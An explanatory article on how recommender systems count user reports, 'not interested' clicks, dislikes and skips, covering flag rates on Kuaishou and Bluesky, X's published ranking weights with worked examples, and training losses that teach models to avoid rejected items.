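# User reports and negative feedback as training and evaluation signals for recommender systems

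## What are user reports and negative feedback, and how often do people give them?

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person, and in what order. TikTok, Facebook and YouTube use recommender systems for their feeds, and online shops use them to suggest products. These systems learn mostly from signs of attention or approval, such as clicks, views, likes, shares and purchases. But people also object to items when they report a post, press "not interested", dislike a video, block an account, or just swipe on. *Negative feedback* is any signal that a person does not want an item. A *user report*, or flag, is a narrower kind of signal, which notifies the platform that an item may break its rules or the law.

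User reports and negative feedback seem like a natural way to correct a recommender system that selects content based on what gets attention. How much they can correct depends on what users mean by them and how many users give them.

### How a recommender works

A large platform has a fraction of a second to pick a handful of items from millions, so it works in two stages. *Retrieval* quickly narrows the catalogue to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. *Ranking* then applies a slower, more accurate model to each candidate and puts them in order. The code that X (2026) published for its "For You" feed has this structure. It gathers posts from accounts the person follows, adds posts that a machine-learning retrieval step finds elsewhere, and ranks them all with a single neural network.

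The ranking model predicts how likely a person is to click on an item, like it, comment on it, or watch it for long. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results to get the item's *ranking score*. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. It describes this kind of weighted sum as the typical core of a ranking algorithm, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

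The predictions come from models trained on logs. The log records what a person did after each *impression* (one showing of one item to one person), and that outcome becomes a *training label*, the answer the model learns to predict. The log holds reactions only to items that earlier versions of the recommender showed, a problem researchers call *exposure bias*. To address this bias, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRand*, inserted randomly chosen videos into ordinary feeds for two weeks at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users. Their dataset is also one of the few public ones that include objections.

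Engineers test changes to the model or the weights with an *A/B test*, in which they randomly assign users to the current system or the changed one and compare outcomes. The experiments that decide a launch usually last one to two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Besides the measure it hopes to improve, a team may set *guardrail metrics*, which must not get worse for the change to go ahead.

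### The signals, from a report to a skip

*Explicit feedback* is a deliberate statement by the user, such as a dislike. *Implicit feedback* is what the platform infers from behaviour, such as skipping. The common signals are roughly as follows, though their names and consequences vary between services.

| Signal | What it can mean | Who receives it | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | A suspected breach of the rules, but also offence, disagreement or spite | Moderators, human or automated; sometimes the recommender too | Several taps, often through a menu of reasons |
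| "Not interested" | Wrong topic, wrong moment, seen it already, or real disgust | The recommender, for that person's own feed | Usually a menu and a tap or two |
| Dislike or downvote | A poor item, or a view the person opposes | The recommender; on some sites, a score that moves the item for everyone | One tap |
| Hide | A wish to get this one item out of sight | The person's own feed, and often the recommender | One tap if the button sits on the post |
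| Mute | Too much of one account or one subject, with no wish for a quarrel | The person's own feed; the other account normally gets no notice | A few taps |
| Block | Fear, harassment, or a firm wish for no contact | The platform, which cuts contact; the other person can often find out | A few taps |
| Low rating | Disappointment, often with something the person chose | The recommender; in shops, also the seller and other buyers | A tap, or a written review |
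| Skip | Boredom, hurry, dislike or shock | The platform's log, automatically | None |

A report differs from other negative feedback mainly in where it goes. On the social network Bluesky, a human moderator checks it against the site's guidelines, according to the company's transparency report for 2025 (Bluesky, 2026). Cunningham and colleagues note that filing a report does not necessarily affect what that user sees later. According to *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), an interview study of people who flag content, flagging is also often the only way for users to ask a platform to act against an item. The interviewees flagged partly to help keep shared spaces clean. So a report may be meant to help other users, whereas "not interested" concerns only the user's own feed.

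Star ratings are an imprecise measure of negative feedback. In *Towards User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe, for example, a buyer who gives a smartphone four stars but complains that the battery drains too fast. A conventional model uses only the rating, so it misses the complaint. Many studies make the opposite mistake and treat any rating below about three out of five as a sign that the item was unwanted or even harmful, though a viewer might give a film two stars only because it was dull. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) object to this shortcut in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, and to treating every skipped song as unwanted.

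Skips are more common than explicit negative feedback. In *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail*, Chen, Chen and colleagues use data from the Chinese service Tencent News and count a video as implicitly rejected when the person watches less than 30% of it. They acknowledge that such signals are noisy and carry little information.

Some platforms have begun to accept objections in ordinary language, which would avoid part of the problem. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes Facebook controls, announced in October 2026, that take feedback in the user's own words. This feedback is only one input, which Meta combines with its existing signals.

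### Unwanted content and violating content

*Unwanted content* is content that a particular person does not want to see, whether or not it breaks any rule. *Violating content* breaks the platform's rules or the law, whether or not anyone objects to it. Many of the difficulties with negative feedback arise because content can be one without being the other.

People often reject content that is harmless or at least permitted. Chen and colleagues describe a user whose interests included food, babies and animals. A recommender that matched on topic offered her a video of rabbits being grilled at an outdoor barbecue, and she complained that it was cruel and made her feel ill. Nothing in the example suggests that the video broke a rule, and she had not lost interest in food videos. The same thing happens at scale on Bluesky, where users filed 1.99 million harassment reports in 2025, of which 1.86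 million fell into a catch-all category. Bluesky attributes this partly to how it converted its older categories, and partly to behaviour that is rude or unkind but isn't hate speech or targeted abuse.

Someone who enjoys a pirated film, or a hoax that supports their political views, has little reason to report it, and a recommender that learns from attention will treat their viewing as a success. People can also pay attention to content they don't like. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the platform's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

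A platform that treated every objection as proof of a violation would therefore remove a lot of legitimate material. It would also miss violating content that viewers liked if it assumed that anything without objections was acceptable.

### What a flag can express

*What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014) opens with a photograph on Facebook of two men kissing, a still from the British soap opera *EastEnders*. Several users flagged it as graphic sexual content, and Facebook removed it. Critics pointed out that straight kisses drew no such response, and Facebook eventually restored the picture and apologised. The users really did object to the picture, but their flags were not good evidence that it broke Facebook's rules.

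Crawford and Gillespie attribute the problem to how little information a flag conveys. On Vine, a short-video service of the time, users could press "report" but couldn't give a reason, indicate how serious the problem was, or withdraw the report. YouTube offered menus and sub-menus, a field for the moment in the video where the problem occurred, and a text box of up to 500 characters. Longer menus help platforms sort reports, for example by moving suspected child abuse to the front of the queue, but they still limit users to the platform's own list of violations. No service let users mark something as troubling but worth keeping, or object to the rule itself.

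Reporting menus have grown since then. Bluesky went from six broad categories to 39 specific reasons during 2025. Even so, 22% of that year's reports were classified as "Other", partly because Bluesky could not confidently match some older reports to the new reasons.

Users' motives for flagging are just as hard to determine. Crawford and Gillespie list flags used as a prank between friends, in a fight between professional competitors, as revenge for an offence elsewhere, or as part of a bullying campaign. Platforms often cannot tell these flags from sincere complaints. YouTube has at times kept videos despite flags. It kept the heavily flagged footage of Neda, a woman shot during the 2009 Iranian protests, because it considered the video newsworthy, even though it judged it graphic enough to break its rules on violence.

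The vast majority of viewers nearly always don't flag what they watch, and a view count doesn't distinguish between their reasons. They may approve of the item or be indifferent to it. They may also have been offended but not bothered to flag it, not known the button was meant for them, or disliked the item but believed it should stay up.

### How often people object

The best public figures come from De Toni and colleagues' analysis of KuaiRand, a Kuaishou dataset that covers about 27,000 people from 8 April to 8 May 2022. Roughly 29% of them gave negative feedback on at least one video during that month.

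De Toni and colleagues then looked only at people who had objected at least once. After some data cleaning, this group had 7,601 users and 56 million viewings. Even in this group, objections were rare. About 60% flagged at most one in every 1,000 videos they saw, and only 3.9% of the group, or about 1% of everyone in the sample, flagged one in 100 or more. The median user in the group saw 4,623 videos in a month, so someone who watched that many and flagged one in 1,000 would have left fewer than five flags.

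If anything, these numbers overstate how often the typical user gives negative feedback. Gao and colleagues started with over 200,000 people and kept only those who had received at least ten of the randomly inserted videos. That rule favours people who watch a lot, and they had more chances than most to see something objectionable.

People also rarely give this kind of feedback on other services, though the figures measure different things. In 2025, 1.24 million people, about 3% of Bluesky's users, submitted 9.97 million reports, an average of eight each. At Tencent News, Chen and colleagues put explicit signals such as dislikes and comments at about 0.3% of all interactions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 internal Facebook analysis in which negative reactions were used about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

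People give little negative feedback partly because of how interfaces are designed. On Kuaishou, both "do not recommend" and "report" take several taps, and De Toni and colleagues suspect that many people skip instead. Jonathan Stray, one of the organisers of the platform workshop, says in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that only 1% or 2% of users touch the controls over their feeds. He says people use the small X on Facebook and Instagram posts quite a bit more, because it is on every post. One platform at the workshop had raised participation as much as tenfold with measures such as prompts and more visible buttons.

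Could the plentiful signal, watch time, fill in for the scarce one? De Toni and colleagues computed the share of each video's length that the person watched, and compared flagged videos with unflagged ones. The two distributions looked much the same, with a tall peak near zero and another near a complete viewing. The consequence follows from Bayes' rule. For any watch time *w*,

odds of a flag given *w* = (how common *w* is among flagged videos ÷ how common *w* is among unflagged videos) × overall odds of a flag.

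If the distributions match, the fraction in brackets is 1 for every *w*, so knowing how long someone watched doesn't change the odds of an objection. The comparison pools all people and all videos, so a model with more information about each might still predict objections better by using watch time. De Toni and colleagues suggest that very short views could serve as an early warning. Their own data give little support for this, since 21% of all interactions involved no watching and hardly any of those ended in a flag.

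Nearly 9% of the group flagged a video only the second time they saw it. They had watched for half a second on average the first time and almost eleven seconds the second, so the longer viewing didn't mean they enjoyed the video, nor did the lack of a flag the first time mean they accepted it. Kuaishou's log could still have recorded the second viewing as interest. According to the dataset's documentation by Gao and colleagues, a video longer than seven seconds in the autoplay feed counts as "clicked" once it has played for more than seven seconds. Trattner makes the general point that people finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or because they are checking whether it is true.

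Flagging a video did not reliably keep it from reappearing, and about 8% of the group saw a video again after flagging it. These cases made up only around 0.1% of repeated videos, and the dataset does not include the ranking scores that might explain them.

All the Kuaishou figures combine reports with "do not recommend" requests. De Toni and colleagues treat the two as a single yes-or-no flag, and the log has only one field for deliberate rejection, "is_hate", so it doesn't show which flags alleged a violation and which expressed a preference. Separate counts of reports and of requests for less similar content exist only as averages for each video. The rate of reports alone can't be higher than the rates above and is probably a good deal lower.

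Although these signals are scarce and ambiguous, platforms and researchers use them in three ways. First, they use them as a penalty or a training signal, either lowering an item's ranking score when they predict that a user will object to it or training the model to steer away from what people reject. Second, they filter flagged items out of the training data or the feed, as De Toni and colleagues go on to attempt. Third, they use them as a measure, most simply through the *report rate*, which is the number of reports divided by the number of impressions over a stated period.

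Reports and negative feedback have to meet the strictest requirements when they are used as a measure. A penalty based on objections can work tolerably well if the objections track what people do not want. A report rate meant to show what moderation missed has to track *prevalence*, the share of all impressions that are of violating content, which platforms usually estimate by reviewing a random sample. But the report rate also depends on the *reporting propensity*, the probability that a person who sees a violating item reports it. If that probability changes, the report rate can change while prevalence stays the same.

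## How does a ranking formula count the chance that someone will object?

A platform can include objections in the weighted sum behind a ranking score by giving them a negative weight. For one viewer and one post, the score is

score = *w*₁ × *P*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ + … + *w*ₙ × *P*ₙ,

where each *P* is the predicted probability of one action by this viewer, and each *w* is the weight on that action. With a negative weight on reports, a post loses points whenever the model expects the viewer to report it, even if nobody has reported it yet.

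X is the clearest example because it has published its weights. No other major social network has opened up parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

### X's weights from 2023 to 2026

Twitter, now X, first released its recommendation code in March 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. Twitter had to publish the weights separately because it changed them often and stored them outside the main code. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page built on those figures, lists a weight of −369 for a report and −74 for "negative feedback". Social Media Today describes negative feedback as the chance that a user would tap "show less often",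 or block or mute the author.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found 30 weights in the next big release, from September 2025. All had a default of zero, and X loaded the real values from outside the code, so only the allowed range of each weight was visible. The report weight could lie anywhere from −20,000 to 0, so it could lower a score but never raise it, while 22 of the other weights could be positive or negative.

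X published a rewritten version of the system in January 2026 and added the weights in August, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which cites a TechCrunch report. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) lists all the weights. By August, the model predicted each kind of objection separately.

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
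|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the link to share it | not listed | 20 |
| Block | part of a single −74 | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | part of a single −74 | −43.2 |
| Mute | part of a single −74 | −58.8 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

X has kept adjusting the weights. By December 2026, it had changed the weight on "not interested" to −55.72 and the weight on a like to 0.708, but had left those on reports, mutes and blocks unchanged.

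Multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves the order of the posts unchanged, so a change in one weight matters only relative to the others. The penalty for "not interested" grew by 29% between August and December, but the weight on a like grew by 42%, so the penalty fell from about 86 to 79 times the weight of a like. Whether the report penalty grew between 2023 and August 2026 depends on the weight used for comparison, since it fell from 738 to 468 times the weight of a like but rose from 27 to 47 times the weight of a reply.

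### A worked example

Suppose the model gives a viewer a 5% chance of liking a post and a 1% chance of replying to it. With the August weights, and ignoring every other action, the post earns

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.075.

Now add the chance that the same viewer will report it.

| Predicted chance of a report | Points lost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.075 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0234 | 0.0516 |
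| About 1 in 3,100 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.234 | −0.159 |

So a predicted chance of about 1 in 3,100 is enough to cancel everything the post gained from likes and replies. For the other objections the chance has to be higher: about 1 in 780 for a mute, 1 in 580 for "not interested", and 1 in 420 for a block.

A post can drop out of the feed long before its score reaches zero, because it competes with other posts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, X gathers a few thousand candidates for a request, keeps the 50 that rank highest and shows 35. A predicted report chance of 1 in 10,000 lowers the example post's score by 31%, which could easily push it out of the top 50.

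The same risk of a report can matter less when the viewer and the author follow each other, because X then adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts, which makes it 20. The example post would then score 0.225, and a predicted report chance of about 1 in 1,040 would cancel that.

### What happens below zero

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X's code compresses negative scores into a narrow band just above zero. A post with a score of −0.159 still ranks below every post whose original score was zero or more, and above a post that started at −0.3.

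This step matters because X then multiplies the scores. For example, it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75 to rank them lower. That discount would raise a score of −0.159 to −0.119. Making all scores positive first ensures that the discount lowers them.

A post with the lowest possible score could still appear if there were too few others. X uses a separate set of visibility rules to decide whether to show a post, put it behind a warning or drop it, and these rules are stricter for posts from strangers than for posts from accounts the viewer follows. The negative weights therefore deal mainly with unwanted content. They lower the score of a post that the viewer is likely to report, whether or not it violates a policy.

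### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

The weights apply to predictions, so dividing one by another doesn't show how many likes cancel a report. After the August release, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that a single report cancels 468 likes. The *Engagement Weight Calculator* makes the same mistake with the older numbers and gives 738 as the number of likes a post needs to overcome one report. Foreground Digital correctly explains that the weights apply to predictions, but still says that one report outweighs many likes.

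The formula uses the probabilities that one viewer will like or report the post, not counts of likes and reports. Since a probability can't be higher than 1, the like term can never add more than 0.5 to the score, so the formula can't add up 468 likes. The 468-to-1 ratio applies to changes in these probabilities. If the predicted chance of a report rises by 0.01 percentage points, the predicted chance of a like has to rise by 4.68 percentage points to keep the score the same.

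An actual report can still affect a post in other ways, since it may reach moderators or become a training label that changes later predictions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* says that the formula therefore doesn't rule out harm from coordinated reporting.

The report weight is so large mainly because reports are so rare. If it were only −0.5, equal in size to the weight for a like, a post with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being reported would lose 0.0005 points out of 0.075. That is less than 1%, so the predicted chance of a report would barely affect the ranking.

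In documentation quoted in the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, Twitter explained that it first chose the weights so that each action contributed about the same amount to the score on average, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. Under the original rule, a report weight 738 times the size of the like weight would mean only that the model predicted likes 738 times as often as reports. According to a similar comment that Foreground Digital found in the 2026 code, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens.

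A weight is therefore a poor guide to how seriously X takes an objection. A mute has nearly twice the weight of a block, although blocking is usually the more drastic step. X may consider mutes more informative, or people may mute less often than they block, and the published numbers are not enough to tell which.

### Why the probabilities have to be accurate

A large weight also magnifies the model's errors. Suppose the true chance of a report is 1 in 10,000 but the model predicts 3 in 10,000. That error of 0.02 percentage points lowers the example post's score from 0.0516 to 0.0048, a drop of about 90%. An error of the same size in the predicted chance of a like would change the score by only 0.0001.

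The model's probabilities thus have to be *calibrated*. Among all the impressions to which it assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance of a report, about 1 in 10,000 should end in one. A common measure called AUC checks only whether the model puts posts in the right order of risk. It is based on how often a reported post received a higher probability than an unreported one. If the model doubled all its report probabilities, its AUC would stay the same, but every post would lose twice as many points.

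AlgoMaster, a site that teaches system design, recommends checking both for each predicted action. For calibration, it suggests sorting impressions into ten groups by predicted probability and comparing the predictions in each group with what people did. That works well for likes, but rarer actions need far more data. Measuring a true rate of 5% with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 1,900 impressions, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about a million. Ten equal groups are also too coarse for reports, because the few posts risky enough to lose their whole score may all sit in the top group, along with many less risky ones.

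Calibration can also lapse when the platform changes its buttons. If a more visible button makes people press "not interested" ten times as often and the model learns to predict the higher rate, the same weight will subtract ten times as many points, though nobody likes the posts any less. The engineers would have to lower the weight to restore the previous balance.

Even a perfectly calibrated model predicts only whether a person will report a post, not whether the post will upset them. For someone who never reports anything, the correct probability is close to zero for every post, so the penalty for predicted reports, the largest in the formula, hardly affects their feed.

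### How much Meta discloses

Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes in prose how several machine-learning models work together using signals that change frequently. Outsiders can learn from this what kinds of information the system uses, but without the weights they can't repeat the calculation above for Facebook or tell whether a predicted objection lowers a post's score a lot or hardly at all.

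Facebook's emoji reactions show why the size and sign of a weight matter. When the company introduced them, it gave all of them, including the angry face, five times the weight of a thumbs-up. Internal evidence showed that the high weight on the angry face led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. Some people who pressed it were presumably objecting to the post, but the formula still raised the post's score.

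### What the weights leave unknown

X's formula multiplies each weight, such as −234 for a report, by a probability from a trained model. *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the August release, lists the live model's learned parameters among the things that X withheld, along with the way it builds each user's history of actions. Outsiders therefore can't find out what probability X gave to a real post, even though Keith Coleman, X's head of product, told TechCrunch that they could run the ranker themselves.

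Narayanan argued in 2023 that this problem affects any social media platform that publishes its code, since releasing the models or the data behind them would violate users' privacy. He also considered the data much more important than the code. Models trained on the same data by different methods tend to behave more alike than models trained on different data by the same method. When a model predicts objections, the data determine whose reports it learned from and which posts it learned to associate with those reports.

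More of the system is also learned now. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann points out that earlier versions of the code openly showed special treatment of Elon Musk's posts, whereas the newer system leaves the selection to a large neural network. If that network had learned to overestimate how often people report posts in a certain dialect or with a certain political view, the ranking formula's weights would look the same.

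The average predicted probability of a report is missing too, so readers can't work out how many points the report term takes from a typical post, or whether the −234 weight has a large or small effect on the ranking. Even if they could, the points would not translate directly into views. Narayanan made this argument about an older rule that multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Their reach might have grown by more or less than that, and Twitter could only have found out by running an A/B test. Similarly, X would have to compare feeds with and without the negative weights to know how many unwanted posts they keep out.

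The public numbers may not be the ones in use. Bekavac and Mayer note that X sets such values while the system is running and can give different values to different experimental groups.

### Does the feed match what people care about?

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the results of X's ranking from the outside. They recruited 715 active X users in the United States in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants stated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature, and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed.

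The researchers measured which posts from accounts the participants followed were favoured by the "For You" feed. They compared the values in those posts with each person's own, using a rank correlation that runs from 1 (the same order of priorities) to −1 (the opposite order). The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values the feed promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with their own. The mismatch was clear for Democrats, at −0.23, and slight for Republicans, at −0.04. In a replication, the figure for Republicans was just above zero.

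The participants' behaviour suggests a reason. They mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but whether they replied to a post was almost uncorrelated with that fit (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Epstein and colleagues propose that people, and Democrats in particular, reply to posts to argue with them. X weights replies heavily, so it shows these users more such posts, which provoke more replies. The study doesn't support the broader claim in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since likes and reposts mostly went to posts that fitted users' values.

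The explanation is plausible but rests on little data. Epstein and colleagues recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagements were replies, which would be about 65. They also cite the 2023 formula, in which a reply had 27 times the weight of a like. Nobody outside X knows the ratio in autumn 2024, and by August 2026 it had fallen to 10. They acknowledge that the mechanism still needs a causal test.

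If they are right, the formula can raise a post's score when it predicts an objection. Under the August weights, a 1% chance of a reply adds 0.05 to the score, whether the reply is angry or friendly. A predicted probability of about 1 in 860 that the user will choose "not interested" would cancel that gain. Someone who argues with a post but never uses the menu will probably get more posts like it.

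The study can't show how well the negative weights work, because the researchers recorded no reports, mutes, blocks or "not interested" clicks. Whatever penalties X applied in 2024 were not enough to align the feed with people's values, but the mismatch might have been worse without them. The comparison also left out posts from strangers. A post that expresses values the reader doesn't share isn't necessarily unwanted, since some people follow their opponents on purpose.

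Milli and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring unwanted content in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, which compared users' stated preferences for the tweets in Twitter's ranked timeline and in a chronological one. Users only slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, and they were less likely to prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. Yet in Twitter's internal A/B tests, the ranked timeline had made people spend more time on the platform. A team that chose its weights by time spent would have considered that a success, even though many users would have preferred different political posts.

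## How is a recommender trained not to recommend what people reject?

The negative weights in a ranking formula act only on candidates that retrieval has already picked. If the retrieval model keeps picking videos by a creator the user dislikes, the ranking stage has to lower their scores every time, and the user will still see some of them. Engineers can also change the *loss*, the quantity that training minimizes, so that the model learns from the items people reject as well as the ones they like.

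### What a model learns from likes alone

Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, start from a common kind of retrieval model, which reads a person's recent interactions in order and predicts what they will engage with next. A neural network condenses the history into a vector (a list of numbers), and every item has a vector of the same length. The item's score *z* is the dot product of the two, which is high when they point the same way. The model turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across the catalogue:

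*p* = exp(*z*) ÷ (the sum of exp(*z*) over all items).

For an item the person liked, the usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the item. This loss is near zero when *p* is high and large when *p* is low.

Because the probabilities add up to 1, raising one item's probability lowers the others. Training on a like pushes down every other item's score in proportion to its current probability, whether the person has rejected that item or never seen it, so it also pushes down some unseen items the person would have loved.

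Adding up the scores of millions of items is slow, so many systems compare each liked item with a few random ones. Mei, Bembom and Ehmann (2024) point out in *Hard Negative Sampling for Music Recommendation* that random items are usually irrelevant, so they are too easy to tell apart from liked ones. Their model for the music service Pandora would score above 99% at telling liked songs from random ones. The useful task is much harder, because the model has to rank similar songs on a station the listener has already chosen.

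A model trained only on likes also has trouble following an instruction to avoid something. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) compares two film recommenders that work from written summaries of a person's taste, one trained on likes only and the other on likes and dislikes. When the summary was changed to reject a genre, only the model trained on both consistently recommended less of it.

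### The "not-to-recommend" loss

Wang and colleagues add a second term to the loss for items that people rejected:

loss = −Σ *r* log *p* (over liked items) − Σ *w* log(1 − *p*) (over rejected items).

Here *r* and *w* are weights that the engineers choose for each label. The second term is close to zero when the model gives a rejected item a low probability, and grows as that probability approaches 1.

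To see how hard this term pushes, take the derivative of −log(1 − *p*) with respect to the item's score. The derivative with respect to *p* is 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). The derivative of *p* with respect to the score is *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying them gives

1 ÷ (1 − *p*) × *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*.

So the push on a rejected item equals the probability the model gave it, times the weight *w*. It is large when the model was recommending the item strongly and close to zero when the item was already unlikely.

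Training lowers a rejected item's score partly by turning the person's vector away from the item's, which also tends to lower the scores of items with similar vectors. Disliking one prank video can therefore make the recommender less likely to suggest another.

A simpler option is to keep the ordinary loss and give rejected items a negative weight, so that their term becomes +*w* log *p*. Wang and colleagues advise against this because the gradient can grow without limit as *p* approaches zero. The derivative of log *p* is 1 ÷ *p*, which is 100 for an item with a probability of 1% and 10,000 for one with a probability of 0.01%. The gradient with respect to the item's score, however, is *w*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds *w* but doesn't shrink as *p* falls. Since log *p* has no lower limit, training can always reduce the loss by making rejected items even less likely.

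If the weight and step size are both 1 and the other items' scores stay fixed, one step on the not-to-recommend loss lowers the score of an item with a probability of 0.2 by 0.2. This multiplies the item's odds by e^−0.2, or about 0.82, so the odds fall from 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 to 0.205 and the probability falls to 0.170. The negative weight lowers the score by 0.8 instead.

| Probability before the step | After a step with −log(1 − *p*) | After a step with a negative weight |
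|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.170 | 0.101 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0037 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00009999 | 0.000037 |

The change in the bottom right corner doesn't help the user, because the item was never going to appear. But training had to move the item's score by almost a full point to make that change, by changing parameters that other items share.

### What happened on a live platform

Wang and colleagues tested the loss at Google, on a short-form content platform with billions of users. Later stages of the platform's recommender already respond to negative feedback, so the experiment measured the added effect of better training. They compared three changes with a retrieval model that did not use dislikes.

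| Change to the retrieval model | Dislike rate on the homepage |
|---|---|
| Mark disliked items in the input history | −0.34% (not statistically significant) |
| Drop disliked items from the input history | −0.84% |
| Mark them in the input and also use them as training labels | −2.44% |

The first row is perhaps the most informative. The model's input included what each person had disliked, but training rewarded it only for predicting what they would like next, so training did little to make it use the dislikes. When dislikes were used as labels, training penalised the model whenever it gave a high probability to something the person went on to dislike.

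Dislikes fell by 2.44%, and repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.60%. The number of people who dismissed an item fell by 2.05%, while the number of viewers fell by only 0.14%. The fall in dismissals matters because the model was not trained on them. If only dislikes had fallen, the model might have been recommending items that annoy people without making them press the dislike button.

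In the platform's full-screen feed, the dislike rate fell by 1.10% and repeated dislikes of a creator by 7.10%. A model-based estimate of satisfied viewing didn't change, and unsatisfied viewing fell by 0.35%. So the dislike labels removed some bad recommendations there without noticeably improving the good ones.

Skips had a different effect when Wang and colleagues used skipped items as negative labels in the full-screen feed. Their measure of overall enjoyment rose by 0.40%, the number of people active for at least an hour a day by 0.61%, and the diversity of recommendations by 0.88%. Repeated skips of the same creator fell by 1.44%. The researchers had expected skips to help more broadly because there are so many of them.

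*Understanding and Modeling Passive-Negative Feedback for Short-video Sequential Recommendation* (2023) goes further, concluding that deliberate objections are too sparse to improve a preference model much. Google's result suggests that this conclusion is too pessimistic if the aim is to reduce objections, though the conclusion is consistent with the lack of change in satisfaction.

Kuaishou has also trained on skips at the ranking stage. Pan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System*, count a view of under three seconds as negative and train the model to predict it alongside two kinds of longer view. In a week-long test, people pressed "reduce similar videos" 0.251% less often, and total viewing time rose by 0.160%. The comparison system lacked the component that processes short and long views together,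 so the skips may account for only part of the improvement.

### Negative rewards in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring it the most reward over time. A recommender's action is showing an item, and its reward depends on what the person does. An influential early paper on negative feedback didn't use negative rewards for rejected items, even though such rewards seem natural.

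Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendations with Negative Feedback via Pairwise Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a million browsing sessions from the Chinese shop JD.com. They set the reward at 5 for an order, 1 for a click and 0 for a skip. A skip was still a missed opportunity, since showing a better product could have brought a reward. The model estimates *Q*, the expected total reward after showing an item, with later rewards weighted slightly less.

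Skips entered the model in two other ways. First, it read the last ten products the person had skipped as well as the last ten they had clicked or ordered, with separate network layers for each list. Second, the loss compared pairs of products from the same category that had drawn different reactions, such as two phones of which the person clicked one and skipped the other:

loss = (target − *Q* of this item)² − α(*Q* of this item − *Q* of its competitor)².

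The second part rewards the model for giving the two products very different values. Because the difference is squared, the model has to learn from the first part which product should have the higher value. The best value of α was 0.1, so the comparison was secondary.

Zhao and colleagues' full model ranked items in logged sessions better than a version that used only clicks and orders. In a simulator, feeding skips and clicks into one ordinary network did worse than ignoring the skips. Zhao and colleagues did not test the system on live shoppers, and they warn that people may skip a product because they preferred another one or hadn't looked at it closely.

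Kuaishou has since used a truly negative reward. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that generates recommendations directly instead of going through separate retrieval and ranking stages. Each video gets one of three values:

- +1 if the person watched it for unusually long, compared with videos of similar length in their own history, and didn't object to it
- −1 if the person gave explicit negative feedback, such as a dislike
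- 0 otherwise, which removes it from this part of the training.

A video that someone watched to the end and then disliked counts as −1. This rule is sensible because De Toni and colleagues found that watch time hardly differed between flagged videos and the rest.

Negative rewards bring back the problem of the negative weight, sometimes in a worse form. Many methods multiply each update by a ratio, the item's probability under the current model divided by its probability under an earlier version. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, show that the push on a negative item's score is then proportional to

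ratio × (1 − *p*).

If the current model gives a rejected item 20 times its earlier probability, training pushes that probability down 20 times as strongly. Several popular methods set no upper limit on this push, so a few rejected items can dominate the training. Even when the probability hasn't changed, the push is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the item's current probability, so it doesn't shrink as the item becomes unlikely.

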